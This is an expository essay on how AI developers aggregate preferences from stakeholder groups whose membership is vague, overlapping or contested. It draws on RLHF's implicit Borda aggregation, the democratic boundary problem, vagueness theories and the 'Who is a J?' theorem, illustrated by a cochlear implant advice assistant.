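# Aggregating the preferences of stakeholder groups with unclear membership in AI value alignment

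## How AI systems learn from many people, and where groups come in

Value alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides this work into a technical question of how to build values into a system and a normative question of which values to build in and who has the right to choose them. Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude address much of the normative question by collecting and combining judgments from many people. They often sort these people into groups, such as nationalities, professions or communities, to see whose views the result reflects. For many groups, people disagree about who belongs, which makes sorting harder.

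A stakeholder is a person with a claim to have their preferences count in how an AI system behaves. A system's stakeholder population is everyone whose preferences are to count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the people whom a system will affect. Deciding who belongs to this population raises what political theorists call the boundary problem, which is how to decide who may take part in a collective decision before any body is entitled to settle that question. Groups within the population raise further difficulties.

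Parents who have learned that their child is deaf might ask an AI assistant about cochlear implants, electronic devices that bypass damaged parts of the ear and send signals to the hearing nerve. The assistant's developers must choose between answer X, which gives sign language and implants equal space, and answer Y, which leads with referral for an implant. Several groups have a claim to be heard on the choice: signing Deaf people, implant users, people deafened as adults, and hearing parents. The capital D in "Deaf" marks a cultural identity built around a shared language, while a small d refers to hearing loss alone.

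Both answers have serious support. *Hearing Parents' Voices*, an ethics paper, treats implants as an effective therapy for profound hearing loss from the age of twelve months and argues that they appear to be in such children's best interests, at least from the perspective of the hearing world. Clinicians also warn against delay. Lisa Park, who heads a children's implant centre in North Carolina, told Boston 25 News that children who receive implants early tend to catch up, though this is one clinician's testimony, not a trial result. But *Deaf Children Need Rich Language Input from the Start* points out that results vary enormously, that nobody can yet predict which children will benefit, and that many implanted children lack adequate access to spoken language even after years of therapy. In a 2015 position paper, the Canadian Association of the Deaf calls for sign language for every deaf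 child, implanted or not, and objects to professionals who present signing and implants as opposites. A preference for X therefore does not imply opposition to implants.

Better studies could narrow part of this dispute, such as how often an implant without signing gives a child a full first language, but they would not settle the rest. In *Entering the World of Sounds*, an implant user training as a doctor calls deafness a disabling condition that must be remedied. The review *The Ongoing Challenges of Hearing Loss* describes both this medical model and a social one, in which Deafness is a cultural identity and membership of the community is a privilege.

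### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual way to train an assistant on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model already trained to produce text on large amounts of internet writing. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one by some criterion, such as helpfulness. This choice expresses a preference, which here means only that the rater puts one option above another. It doesn't include the rater's reasons, and it may not match the rater's values or the child's interests, which Gabriel treats as different targets for alignment.

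The developers then use these picks to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a rater picking answer X over answer Y depends only on d, the score of X minus the score of Y. The assumed probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the picks in the data most probable.

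In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters no longer take part at this stage, so their disagreements affect the assistant's behavior only through the reward model's scores.

### Pooling is already a voting rule

The fit described above assumes that there is one true set of scores and that human picks vary around it because of noise. When raters disagree because they hold different values, no such set exists. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not who made the comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgments but isn't given to the model. The model gives X one score for both the signer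 who likes it and the parent who does not, so the fitting procedure has to combine their conflicting preferences in some way. A rule that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking is called an aggregation rule, and pooled training includes one even if nobody chose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the alternatives. Suppose the developers add an answer Z, which covers sign language and leaves out implants. 60 per cent of raters rank the answers Y, X, Z, and the other 40 per cent rank them X, Z, Y. Answer X beats Y in 40 per cent of comparisons and Z in all of them, for an average of 70 per cent. Answer Y beats each rival in 60 per cent of comparisons, for an average of 60 per cent. X therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer Y to X. Without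 Z, which no rater ranked first, Y would get the highest score.

Other rules would treat the same raters differently. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda count selects C, instant runoff (which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts) selects A, and a method based on head-to-head majorities selects B. Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that, for rankings, only a dictatorship meets a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. *Differential Voting* (2026) explains that the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a set of scores fits the data, determines which aggregation principle the training follows. A developer who changes the formula may therefore also change the voting rule.

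The Borda result assumes idealised conditions: unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any scores. The outcome can be worse when the scores must take a restricted form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a proof by Ge and others that, when the reward model is linear in an answer's features, the standard fit can rank one answer below another even if every voter prefers the first. It is safe to conclude that real training pipelines follow some aggregation rule, which is close to Borda count in simple settings and hard to name in others.

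Groups influence such a pipeline even if nobody mentions them. A group preference is the view people ascribe to a group, usually an average or majority of its members' preferences, and a group weight is that preference's share of influence on the result. In pooled training, each group's weight depends largely on how many of the comparisons its members supply. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to leave the topic out. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose a great deal. The implant assistant could develop a similar bias. About 90 per cent of Deaf children have hearing parents, according to *The Ongoing Challenges of Hearing Loss*, so a developer who gathered feedback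 from parents using the assistant would hear mostly from hearing parents.

### Three ways to keep disagreement in view

Pluralistic alignment treats human disagreement as part of the alignment target instead of averaging it away. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of it, each requiring different behavior from the assistant.

Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time, requires an answer that covers every reasonable view. A view counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Answer X comes close to this. Steerable pluralism requires the model to reflect a particular perspective faithfully on request, for example when a parent asks how culturally Deaf people see the decision. Distributional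 pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a reference population would. If 70 per cent favoured Y, then 70 per cent of parents would receive Y. This suits a model that simulates survey respondents better than one that advises families, because chance would decide which advice a family got. Sorensen and colleagues say that such randomness is unwelcome where behaviour needs tight control.

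Each of these aims requires specifying whose preferences are the reference. The views held by "significant parts of the population" depend on whether the population is all adults in a country or all deaf adults. Checking whether a reply faithfully represents the Deaf perspective requires deciding whose judgments to check it against. Frequencies of views also have to be measured within a particular population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of a general-purpose model would be, but they don't answer the question.

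Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, build their survey of the field around this gap. They classify each study by its form of pluralism and by its human reference: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Their grid has 38 entries from 29 papers. Fourteen entries use subgroups, and all of these concern steering or matching frequencies. They found no eligible work that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup, so there is little evidence on whether an assistant can represent, for example, the disagreements among signing Deaf people. These counts depend on the survey's search and inclusion rules and do not measure the whole field.

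### Four places where groups enter

Developers cannot ask every stakeholder, so they first recruit raters. Conitzer and colleagues list the channels earlier projects used, including Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. The people who take the work then represent everyone else. A developer who wants the raters to match the stakeholders more closely can draw a stratified sample, in which each group fills a set share of the places. But to set and fill the share for Deaf signers, the developer needs an estimate of how many there are and a way to tell whether an applicant is one.

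Developers also introduce groups when they label the data with facts about the raters. PRISM, a dataset that Wu and Bodhwani discuss, links each participant's profile to that person's feedback on conversations with language models. The options in a profile determine which groups are available in every later step. If participants must choose between "Deaf signer" and "implant user", a signer with an implant has to leave one out.

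Developers who have group labels can train or weight by group. Conitzer and colleagues propose a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers would run it on a large set of profiles representative of the stakeholder population and combine the predicted ratings by a rule stated in advance. This makes the aggregation explicit, which is an improvement over pooling, but the result then depends on the characteristics and the mix of profiles. Wu and Bodhwani observe that if every component gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence even though no one has changed their mind. Weighting groups by their share of the population avoids this only if the groups form a partition, meaning that each person is in exactly one group.

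Developers who ignored groups throughout training may still need to consider them in evaluation. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical model and two groups of equal size. In the first group 80 per cent choose an option, and in the second 20 per cent do, but the model predicts 20 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. Its estimate for the whole population is correct, at 50 per cent, while its estimate for each group is off by 60 points. An evaluator can see the error only by separating the groups, which requires deciding who belongs to each.

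### Vague, overlapping and contested membership

Assigning people to groups can fail for different reasons. One is vague membership, which means that a group has borderline cases that no fact or agreed rule settles. People deafened late in life are such a group. Hearing often fades gradually, and an audiologist can measure the loss to the decibel without finding a point at which a hard-of-hearing person becomes a deafened one. Zou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative study exploring access to online hearing loss information and support*, interviewed Australians about living with hearing loss, and one adult whose hearing was getting worse was unsure whether they were deaf enough. More information about this person's hearing would not have removed the doubt. Cultural belonging can also be gradual. A researcher and hearing-aid user writing in ENT & Audiology News places deaf identity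 on a continuum.

Overlapping membership means that one person belongs to several of the groups being counted. Velez (2026), in *How one woman's story shows the promise and limitations of cochlear implants*, profiles Tiffani Storrs, who was diagnosed as deaf in both ears after the birth of her first child and now has two implants. She clearly belongs both to the group of people deafened as adults and to the group of implant users, so a tally that adds up the groups will count her twice. People who use hearing technology can also belong to the signing community. Hulme, Young and Munro, in *Exploring the lived experiences of British Sign Language (BSL) users*, interviewed eight culturally Deaf, fluent signers who all wear hearing aids, and they warn against interpreting hearing aid use as a rejection of sign language or Deaf culture.

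Contested membership means that people disagree about the criterion for belonging, or about who may set it. The clearest case is a profoundly deaf child whose hearing parents choose an implant. The Canadian Association of the Deaf calls implanted children an important part of the Deaf community, while *Students with hearing impairment at a South African university* reports that the Deaf community rejects such a child as a member. The first statement is a national organisation's policy and the second is a generalisation made in passing, so they show that the dispute exists but not how many Deaf people hold each view. The two sides could agree on every fact about the child and still disagree about whether the child belongs. *Hearing children of Deaf parents* defines a Deaf person as someone who takes pride in being Deaf, aligns with Deaf culture and sign language, and is accepted as Deaf by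 the Deaf community. The last condition makes the dispute hard to settle, because one must already know who is in the community before asking whom it accepts.

To a developer, missing data can look like any of these problems. Hulme and colleagues note that nobody knows how many Deaf signers in the United Kingdom use hearing aids or implants. For most signers the answer is a plain yes or no that a survey could collect, so the gap doesn't mean the group is vague or disputed. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example are also easy to define by a cut-off in family income, which the company did not record. Collecting more data is the right remedy in both cases. It does little for the adult with fading hearing, where someone must either draw a line or let membership come in degrees. For the child with an implant, it only moves the argument to whose opinions about who belongs should go into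 the membership rule, which turns those opinions into a list of members.

The developers of the implant assistant therefore have to decide how to count groups with unclear membership and how to choose between groups that accept no common standard. The second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on who belonged to which group. Someone who sees deafness as a condition to remedy will judge X and Y by how much a child comes to hear and speak, while someone who sees it as a culture will ask whether the child gains a language and a community to use it in. A majority vote would produce an answer, but the losing side would think the majority had applied the wrong test, so it would have no reason to treat the vote as evidence that the answer is right.

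## Who counts as a stakeholder at all

Before the developers of the implant assistant sort people into groups, they have to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Membership in this overall population is unclear too, because a decision affects people to different degrees, which produces borderline cases, and because people disagree about whether being affected is the right test.

Political theorists have studied the same difficulty in states and referendums. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who makes up "the people", and Frederick Whelan gave this question its usual name, the boundary problem, in 1983. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* collects examples, including Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, in which only city residents could vote, though many people argued that suburban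 commuters should too. In another, a unionist and an Irish nationalist in Northern Ireland could both want a referendum on a peace treaty and still reject each other's list of voters.

Voting on who counts as a stakeholder doesn't help, because someone must first decide who can vote. Whelan pointed out that even if everyone agrees that the people affected by a decision should make it, someone still has to identify those people. If that earlier decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, and someone must identify them first. He concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about the boundaries of the democratic group, and Dahl took a similar view. Developers who want to poll "the community" about whose preferences should count face the same regress, since they have to choose whom to poll.

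### Where the regress could stop

In a footnote to *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) suggested that the regress obviously ends when everybody is included. He later withdrew the claim, crediting the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with the point that nothing guarantees that the number of people grows at each step. Suppose the developers of the implant assistant ask current users, nearly all of them hearing parents, who should have a say, and most reply that the users should. If the developers then ask the same users whether they were the right people to ask, they may well get the same reply. The procedure then settles on a small group and never reaches the signing Deaf people outside it.

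Arrhenius's main answer to Whelan, which doesn't depend on the footnote, is that theory and evidence can establish who is affected without the vote Whelan assumes is necessary. They can address which effects on a life matter and who would experience them under each option. He notes that utilitarians likewise don't use the principle of maximising well-being to find out what well-being is. He also distinguishes democracy as an ideal about the fair distribution of power from democracy as a decision method, such as a referendum. An ideal can be too demanding to apply directly and still show which of two workable methods is better.

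This answers the charge that the idea is logically impossible, but someone must still apply the theory, and reasonable people disagree about it. Arrhenius considers holding one vote on what "relevantly affected" means, ideally with everyone taking part, but admits that this is impossible. The developers therefore have to make the first choice themselves, give their reasons and expect challenges from people they left out.

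### Three principles of inclusion

The all-affected principle holds that people should have influence over decisions that relevantly affect them, and that how much influence they have should depend on how much the decision affects them. On Arrhenius's definition, a decision relevantly affects a person if and only if its possible outcomes differ in value for that person, according to some measure of what matters. The best argument for the principle is that some exclusions look plainly wrong. For example, Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes had hardly any democratic influence over its location, although they would arguably have borne most of the harm from a serious accident.

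Under this principle the deaf child has the strongest claim, because the assistant's answer may influence whether the child gets an implant, learns a sign language or does both. Hearing parents also qualify, since the choice shapes how they will communicate with their child. Future deaf people have a stake if today's choices affect how many signers, interpreters and signing schools they will find. But infants and future people cannot state preferences, so someone would have to speak for them, a problem Arrhenius sets aside.

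It is harder to say whether signing Deaf communities abroad count as stakeholders. If parents in their countries use the assistant, its answers could affect who joins those communities. If they don't, the effect is remote, though some members may still find answer Y, which leads with referral for an implant, distressing. Arrhenius argues that distress of this kind need not count. Someone disgusted by what a neighbour reads should have no power over it, even if the disgust seriously harms their well-being. Philosophers call preferences like this "nosy". A signer who fears that the community will shrink might have a nosy preference or face a real loss, depending on whether people have a legitimate interest in the survival of their language community. The principle doesn't settle that by itself.

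Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that having interests at stake is enough to entitle someone to take part in a decision. Job applicants care a great deal about an appointment, and a company's employees may depend on a government contract, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee that decides. They are entitled to fair consideration, but not to a role in the decision. Similarly, a manufacturer of cochlear implants could gain a lot from answer Y, but that is hardly a reason to let it help choose the answer.

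Miller prefers the all-subjected principle in most cases where people have a right to take part. As Dahl formulates it, all adults subject to an association's binding collective decisions are entitled to a say. The argument for it is based on personal autonomy. Laws backed by force open some options in a person's life and close others, which creates a risk of domination. Being able to speak and vote on those laws gives people some protection, which is why they need a say and not just consideration from those who make the laws.

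Applied strictly to the implant assistant, however, the principle yields no stakeholders, because the assistant only gives advice, which parents can ignore. The deaf child comes closest to being subject to it, because the parents' choice binds the child and the assistant may influence that choice. The principle excludes signing communities abroad and future deaf people. If a health service made public funding for treatment depend on the assistant's recommendation, families would be subject to its output and would count as stakeholders. Miller concedes that the principle can be too narrow. A residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings coerces nobody, yet a resident should be able to take part, and he thinks that explaining why requires the all-affected principle. Because the implant assistant only gives advice, it is more like the residents' association than like a state.

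The principle's breadth is also disputed. Arrhenius observes that anyone who travelled to South Africa and broke its laws could face prosecution there, so on a natural reading South African law already binds everyone in the world. Miller replies that a hypothetical threat doesn't shape a person's life in the way that matters.

A third approach, the affinity principle, holds that people should decide together if they already form a community. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, follows the philosopher Andrew Mason in describing a community as people who share values and a way of life, identify with the group and recognise one another as members. She adds solidarity, meaning that members give weight to each other's interests for their own sake. The best argument for the principle is that people who care about each other are more willing to listen, to moderate their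 demands and to accept a decision they dislike. Theorists disagree about whether such ties must exist beforehand or can grow as people cooperate.

Signing Deaf people could qualify under this principle, including those abroad if they and local signers regard each other as one community. Hearing parents might not, because they share a situation but not necessarily a way of life. The principle also requires mutual recognition, so the child's status depends on the disputed question of whether an implanted child belongs to the Deaf community. People not yet born cannot meet this condition because they cannot recognise anyone. A Deaf organisation building an assistant for its own members could use the principle. It is much less suitable for a company whose product advises several communities, because the answers would also affect people outside whichever community the company chose. Arrhenius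 makes the same objection to drawing political boundaries by nationality or culture.

### Does the all-affected principle include everyone?

The all-affected principle fits an advisory system best, but it may include too many people to be useful. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that it would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on any possible decision. As Song reports his reasoning, whom a decision actually affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who decides, which is what the principle is supposed to determine. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any question that might come up.

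Arrhenius rejects the first step. Suppose a group must choose between two policies. The first gives each member 10 units of value and takes 10 from each outsider, while the second gives each member 5 and takes nothing from outsiders. Each outsider has 10 units at stake in this choice, even if the group picks the second policy. The set of affected people therefore depends on the options and not on which option wins, so the definition isn't circular and there is no need to include everyone who might be affected by some other choice. If the effects are uncertain, people's influence can reflect the probability that they have something at stake, which is close to zero for most people and most decisions.

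His reply works for a choice between answers X and Y, in which an adult with no connection to deaf people has little or nothing at stake. But it takes the list of options as given, and changing the list can change who has a stake. If the developers add an answer that recommends a particular brand of implant, they give the employees of rival manufacturers a stake. Goodin's conclusion looks roughly right across all the questions a general-purpose assistant answers, since they cover almost every subject, but the population affected by any single question can be quite small.

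Whelan considered it a serious defect that the principle requires a different set of voters for every decision. This is a smaller problem for developers than for a state, because developers could recruit different raters for questions about deafness and questions about tax. But they would then have to decide which subject each question belongs to. For example, a parent who asks how to help a deaf toddler learn to talk may not mention cochlear implants, but the reply could steer the family towards one.

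Song accepts that the all-affected principle leads towards a worldwide electorate, and for that reason rejects it as the main basis for boundaries. She thinks the principle of including everyone subject to a state's coercion has the same flaw. Political equality requires real opportunities to influence decisions and depends on solidarity, which she thinks an enormous or constantly changing electorate would undermine. She therefore argues that the state's territory should set the limits of the electorate. Laura Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* (2014) defends global democracy as an ideal, with qualifications, against the objection that no global people exists to practise it. Neither position applies directly to the assistant. A separate version for each country would limit the number of people included, but hearing people would still far outnumber signing Deaf people in each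 country.

Miller thinks the debate has focused too much on who votes, which he calls the constituency. He argues that the constituency must be settled together with the domain, which is where and to whom decisions apply, and the scope, which is the range of issues a body may decide. Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and that limit isn't obviously undemocratic. When the three don't match, changing the constituency is only one possible remedy. If a state makes laws that apply to people all over the world, Miller would have it stop making them rather than give all those people a vote.

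The developers of the implant assistant have similar alternatives. If signing Deaf people in another country object that nobody consulted them, the developers could enlarge the constituency by collecting those people's preferences. They could also narrow the domain by no longer offering the assistant in that country, or narrow the scope by having the assistant explain the options without recommending one. Narrowing the scope has limits, because the assistant must still present the options in some order and at some length.

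Miller also warns that being included may not help a minority. It can vote and lose every time, and the majority may even harden its position when newcomers challenge it. Over a long series of decisions, people whose interests overlap can each expect to win sometimes, but not if the same majority always wins. A pool of raters consisting mostly of hearing parents could produce such a majority on every question about deafness, even if the developers had invited every signing Deaf person in the country.

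### Weighting people by what they have at stake

One way to avoid this result is to give more influence to people who have more to gain or lose. Song describes a proposal by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey to make people's power proportional to their stakes in a decision, where the weight of a person's vote is a reasonable measure of power. Song doubts that this would shrink a worldwide electorate very much by giving distant people tiny weights, because one state's decisions often affect the basic interests of people elsewhere. If an American trade decision puts basic needs at risk for many people in Latin America but only lesser concerns for many people in the United States, the proposal would give the Latin Americans more power.

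The weight given to each person's stake can change which answer wins. Suppose 900 hearing parents prefer answer Y and 100 signing Deaf adults prefer answer X. With equal weights, Y wins by 900 to 100. If each signer's stake counts eight times as much as a parent's, Y still wins, by 900 to 800. At ten times, X wins by 1,000 to 900. Choosing the weight requires judgment because stakes can't be measured directly.

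Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take the measure of people's stakes from a theory of justice. Arrhenius is cautious about this because a good measure of welfare may be a poor measure of who deserves a say, as nosy preferences show. In the implant case, people who hold the medical view of deafness would also measure the child's stake differently from people who hold the cultural view, so the measure would reproduce the original dispute. If claimants report their own stakes, each gains by exaggerating. If the developers assign the weights, a company decides what growing up with or without sign language is worth. Implant results vary so much between children that even an agreed measure could give only a rough average.

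People with a stake in a decision can be given forms of influence other than a weighted vote. Arrhenius lists several, such as a veto, a right to join the discussion and a right to put forward proposals. He uses them to answer an objection by Robert Nozick, who points out that if four men propose to a woman, her decision affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius agrees, and gives her a veto while letting the suitors present their case. By the same reasoning, parents could keep the final decision about treatment, Deaf signers could review the assistant's draft answers, and an implant manufacturer could submit evidence.

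Miller objects that this defines "influence" too broadly. An applicant who presents credentials to a committee isn't taking part in its decision. The objection matters here because developers could call almost any consultation "influence" and then ignore what they heard. A right to review drafts gives signers a share in the decision only if the developers must act on the signers' findings or explain why they did not.

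### How writers on AI have drawn the line

Much of the work on combining human judgments for AI starts after someone has chosen whose judgments to combine. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) instead treats that choice as one of three decisions: standing (whose ethical views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them into one view that guides the system). Baum argues that designers must make all three at the start and cannot leave them to the AI. If the developers of the implant assistant asked it to work out whose views matter, its answer would depend on whose judgments they had already used to train it.

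Conitzer and colleagues concentrate on aggregation. They define stakeholders as the people a system will affect, which is a version of the all-affected principle. They also propose predicting ratings from a representative set of profiles, which requires a population for the profiles to represent. Their method can help a developer who has already decided whether signing communities abroad belong to that population, but it cannot be used to make that decision.

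In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats the question of who has standing as central to alignment. He borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means someone who delegates a task to an agent. In his account, an AI system can be misaligned because its objective is a poor substitute for what people really want, because people lack the information to check the system, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. He calls this last source of misalignment the principals axis. It therefore means little to call a system "aligned" without specifying which principals it is aligned with.

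LaCroix divides principals into shareholders, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, who are affected by it. The categories overlap, and he expects the most consequential failures where the two groups differ. By his definitions, a hearing parent who types a question is a shareholder because they use the system and a stakeholder because the answer affects them, while the deaf child is only a stakeholder. Ordinary product feedback would include the parent's views but not the child's. LaCroix also predicts that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more varied people.

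LaCroix's argument is conceptual, and he presents the prediction as a structural claim, not a theorem. The argument is more useful for diagnosis than for deciding who counts as a stakeholder. He holds that institutions determine whose interests are authoritative in practice, through public consultation, stakeholder representation and democratic oversight. But a consultation needs a list of people to consult. He also discusses the suggestion that a fair procedure could replace agreement on values, but he doubts that any real procedure is fully legitimate, because some participants always have more power, expertise and information than others.

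*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026), a paper from human-computer interaction, examines the definition of "stakeholder" used in Value-Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology. The definition counts anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. The paper considers hypothetical software that helps judges sentence defendants by predicting whether they will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the software overestimates reoffending, so the owner is affected, and the definition implies that designers should value the owner's perspective, which Ajmani and colleagues regard as absurd.

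They also imagine an alien legislator whom the people of Earth have properly elected. The alien lives light-years away, never uses the software and doesn't care what happens on Earth. The definition excludes this legislator, although an elected lawmaker seems entitled to a view on how courts use software. The owner's case resembles that of Miller's job applicants, since in both an interest in the outcome does not justify a say. The alien's case illustrates how a person can have a claim to be heard without being affected.

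Ajmani and colleagues turn to the study of organisations for a better definition. R. Edward Freeman introduced the stakeholder concept there in 1984 to help firms plan their strategy. Mitchell, Agle and Wood later required a stakeholder to have at least one of three attributes: power, legitimacy or urgency. People with only urgency, such as a researcher rushing to meet a deadline, rank below those with legitimacy or power. Ajmani and colleagues formally test only legitimacy, which they define as a moral or contractual obligation that the system has towards a person. This definition excludes the prison owner and includes the alien legislator.

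The contractual part of this definition lets a company become a legitimate stakeholder by paying. The definition excludes the prison owner partly because, in the example, the owner isn't a paying client. If the prison company bought the software, it would have a contract and would count. An implant manufacturer could also gain standing by sponsoring the assistant. Removing contracts from the definition would prevent this, but it would leave only moral obligation, and the dispute is about what the developers owe to signing Deaf people abroad or to future deaf people.

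Power is a doubtful criterion for a different reason. A firm planning its strategy has good reason to consider anyone who can help or harm it, but having that power doesn't show that a person's preferences ought to count. Hearing parents have power over the choice, a legitimate claim to be heard and an urgent decision to make, while their child has legitimacy and urgency but no power. If developers ranked people by how many of these attributes they have, the parents would come before the child whose hearing and language are at stake.

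## Deciding who belongs to a vague or contested group

The developers of the implant assistant may want to know what a group of stakeholders prefers, and for that they need a list of its members. People deafened late in life are hard to list because the group has no sharp boundary. The sorites paradox shows why a more accurate hearing test wouldn't help.

Someone who hears nothing quieter than 100 decibels is deaf. It also seems that a tenth of a decibel can't make the difference between being deaf and not, so if one person is deaf, anyone whose hearing is only that much better is deaf too. Applying this second premise 1,000 times implies that a person who hears sounds at 0 decibels, which is normal hearing, is deaf. The premises look true and the reasoning looks valid, but the conclusion is false. Philosophers disagree about what went wrong, and their accounts imply different advice for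 developers.

Suppose eleven people might count as deafened. Seven are clear members, of whom five prefer answer X (equal space for signing and implants) and two answer Y (referral first). The other four are borderline, each with slightly better hearing than the one before, and all four prefer Y. Depending on where the line is drawn, Y gets from two to six votes against five for X.

On one account, the second premise is false because deafness begins at an exact point, though nobody can find out where it is. Timothy Williamson defended this view in *Vagueness* (1994). He argued that people's use of a word fixes its boundary and that slightly different usage would have moved it, so a correct guess about a borderline case would be luck, not knowledge. Developers who accept this should stop looking for the true line and treat membership as an unknown fact with a probability. If the five possible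 lines are equally likely, X has a 60 per cent chance of leading, Y has a 20 per cent chance, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a tie. Critics find it hard to believe that loose everyday usage could fix the boundary at 61.3 decibels rather than 61.4.

Another account treats membership as a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) uses the example of height: people may agree that anyone over two metres is tall but not know what to say about someone of 1.75 metres. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to represent such cases, giving each a degree of membership between 0 and 1. On this view, each step of the paradox is very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up. Developers could give the four borderline people degrees of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and weight their votes accordingly, so that X wins by five to four. The five equally likely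 lines would give these people the same numbers as probabilities, but someone with a 40 per cent probability of membership is either wholly in or wholly out, while someone with a degree of 0.4 is a partial member and there is nothing more to discover. The approach's weakness is that someone must choose the numbers, and nothing about hearing makes 0.6 more accurate than 0.65. A person with a low degree of membership may also still have a lot at stake.

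Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine set out in 1975, a claim about the group is true only if it holds on every admissible boundary. A boundary is admissible if it keeps the clear cases on the correct side. The second premise of the paradox is then false, because every admissible boundary separates some pair of neighbours, though no one pair is separated by all of them. For the eleven people, the claim that more members prefer X than Y holds on three of the five boundaries, so it is neither true nor false, and the developers shouldn't say that the group prefers X. If only two people were borderline, Y could never get more than four votes, and the claim would be true wherever the boundary fell. This is the most useful of the three accounts for reporting what a group prefers, because it needs no probabilities or degrees and lets developers check whether the boundary matters. When the boundary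 matters, the account doesn't help them choose one, and people can disagree about which boundaries are admissible.

All of this assumes that people agree on what to measure, which for deafened people is hearing loss. People don't agree on what to measure for a deaf child with an implant, so no line on a single scale would satisfy everyone. The developers could instead ask people who belongs to the group and combine their opinions.

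### Combining opinions about membership

In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied how a society can decide who belongs to a group. They had in mind institutions that can't avoid the question. Israel's Law of Return, for example, requires a definition of who is Jewish, and if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, someone must first determine who is a Sikh. In their model, each person in a society lists everyone they think belongs to the group, and may include or omit themselves. A membership rule then turns these lists into one official list.

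Kasher and Rubinstein proposed five axioms, or conditions that a rule might have to meet:

- Consensus: a person whom everybody lists is a member, and a person whom nobody lists is not.
- Symmetry: two people get the same status if they hold matching opinions about themselves, each other and everyone else, and everyone else views the two of them alike.
- Monotonicity: a member can't lose her place because one more person lists her, and a non-member can't gain a place because one more person leaves her out.
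- Independence: a person's status depends only on people's opinions about her and on which other people are members.
- The liberal principle: if anyone claims membership, the official list can't be empty, and if anyone denies being a member, it can't include everyone.

They proved that only self-identification, the rule that a person is a member if and only if she says she is, satisfies all five axioms. Suppose that some other rule leaves Rosa off the list although she claims membership. By monotonicity, it would still leave her off if everyone else denied her claim. Let M be the people on the official list in that situation. Now suppose instead that Rosa and the people in M each list themselves and no one else, and that everyone else lists nobody. Consensus keeps everyone else off the official list. Rosa and the people in M are in matching positions, so by symmetry they are all on the list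 or all off it. The liberal principle rules out an empty list, so Rosa is a member. But in both situations Rosa alone lists Rosa, and the other members are exactly the people in M, so independence requires her status to be the same in both. The rule therefore breaks at least one of the axioms. A similar argument covers someone who denies being a member.

Sung and Dimitrov (2005) proved in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* that two of the five axioms are unnecessary, because symmetry, independence and the liberal principle already imply consensus and monotonicity. Kasher and Rubinstein had offered an example for each axiom to show that the other four weren't enough, but two of their examples fail. One was a rule for an odd number of people. It accepts everyone who claims membership if the number of claimants is odd, and everyone who doesn't if the number is even. With three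 people and no claimants, this rule makes all three members, which violates the liberal principle.

A developer who wants to avoid self-identification therefore has to reject symmetry, independence or the liberal principle. Rejecting symmetry would mean treating people in matching positions differently, which is hard to defend. The liberal principle is easier to question, even though it applies only when the official list would otherwise be empty or include everyone. If one person claims to be an audiologist and nobody else accepts the claim, an empty list of audiologists may be correct. Kasher and Rubinstein similarly say that fairness seems to require some self-determination for political groups but not for professional ones. They also warn that their theorem doesn't show that self-identification is right in any real case.

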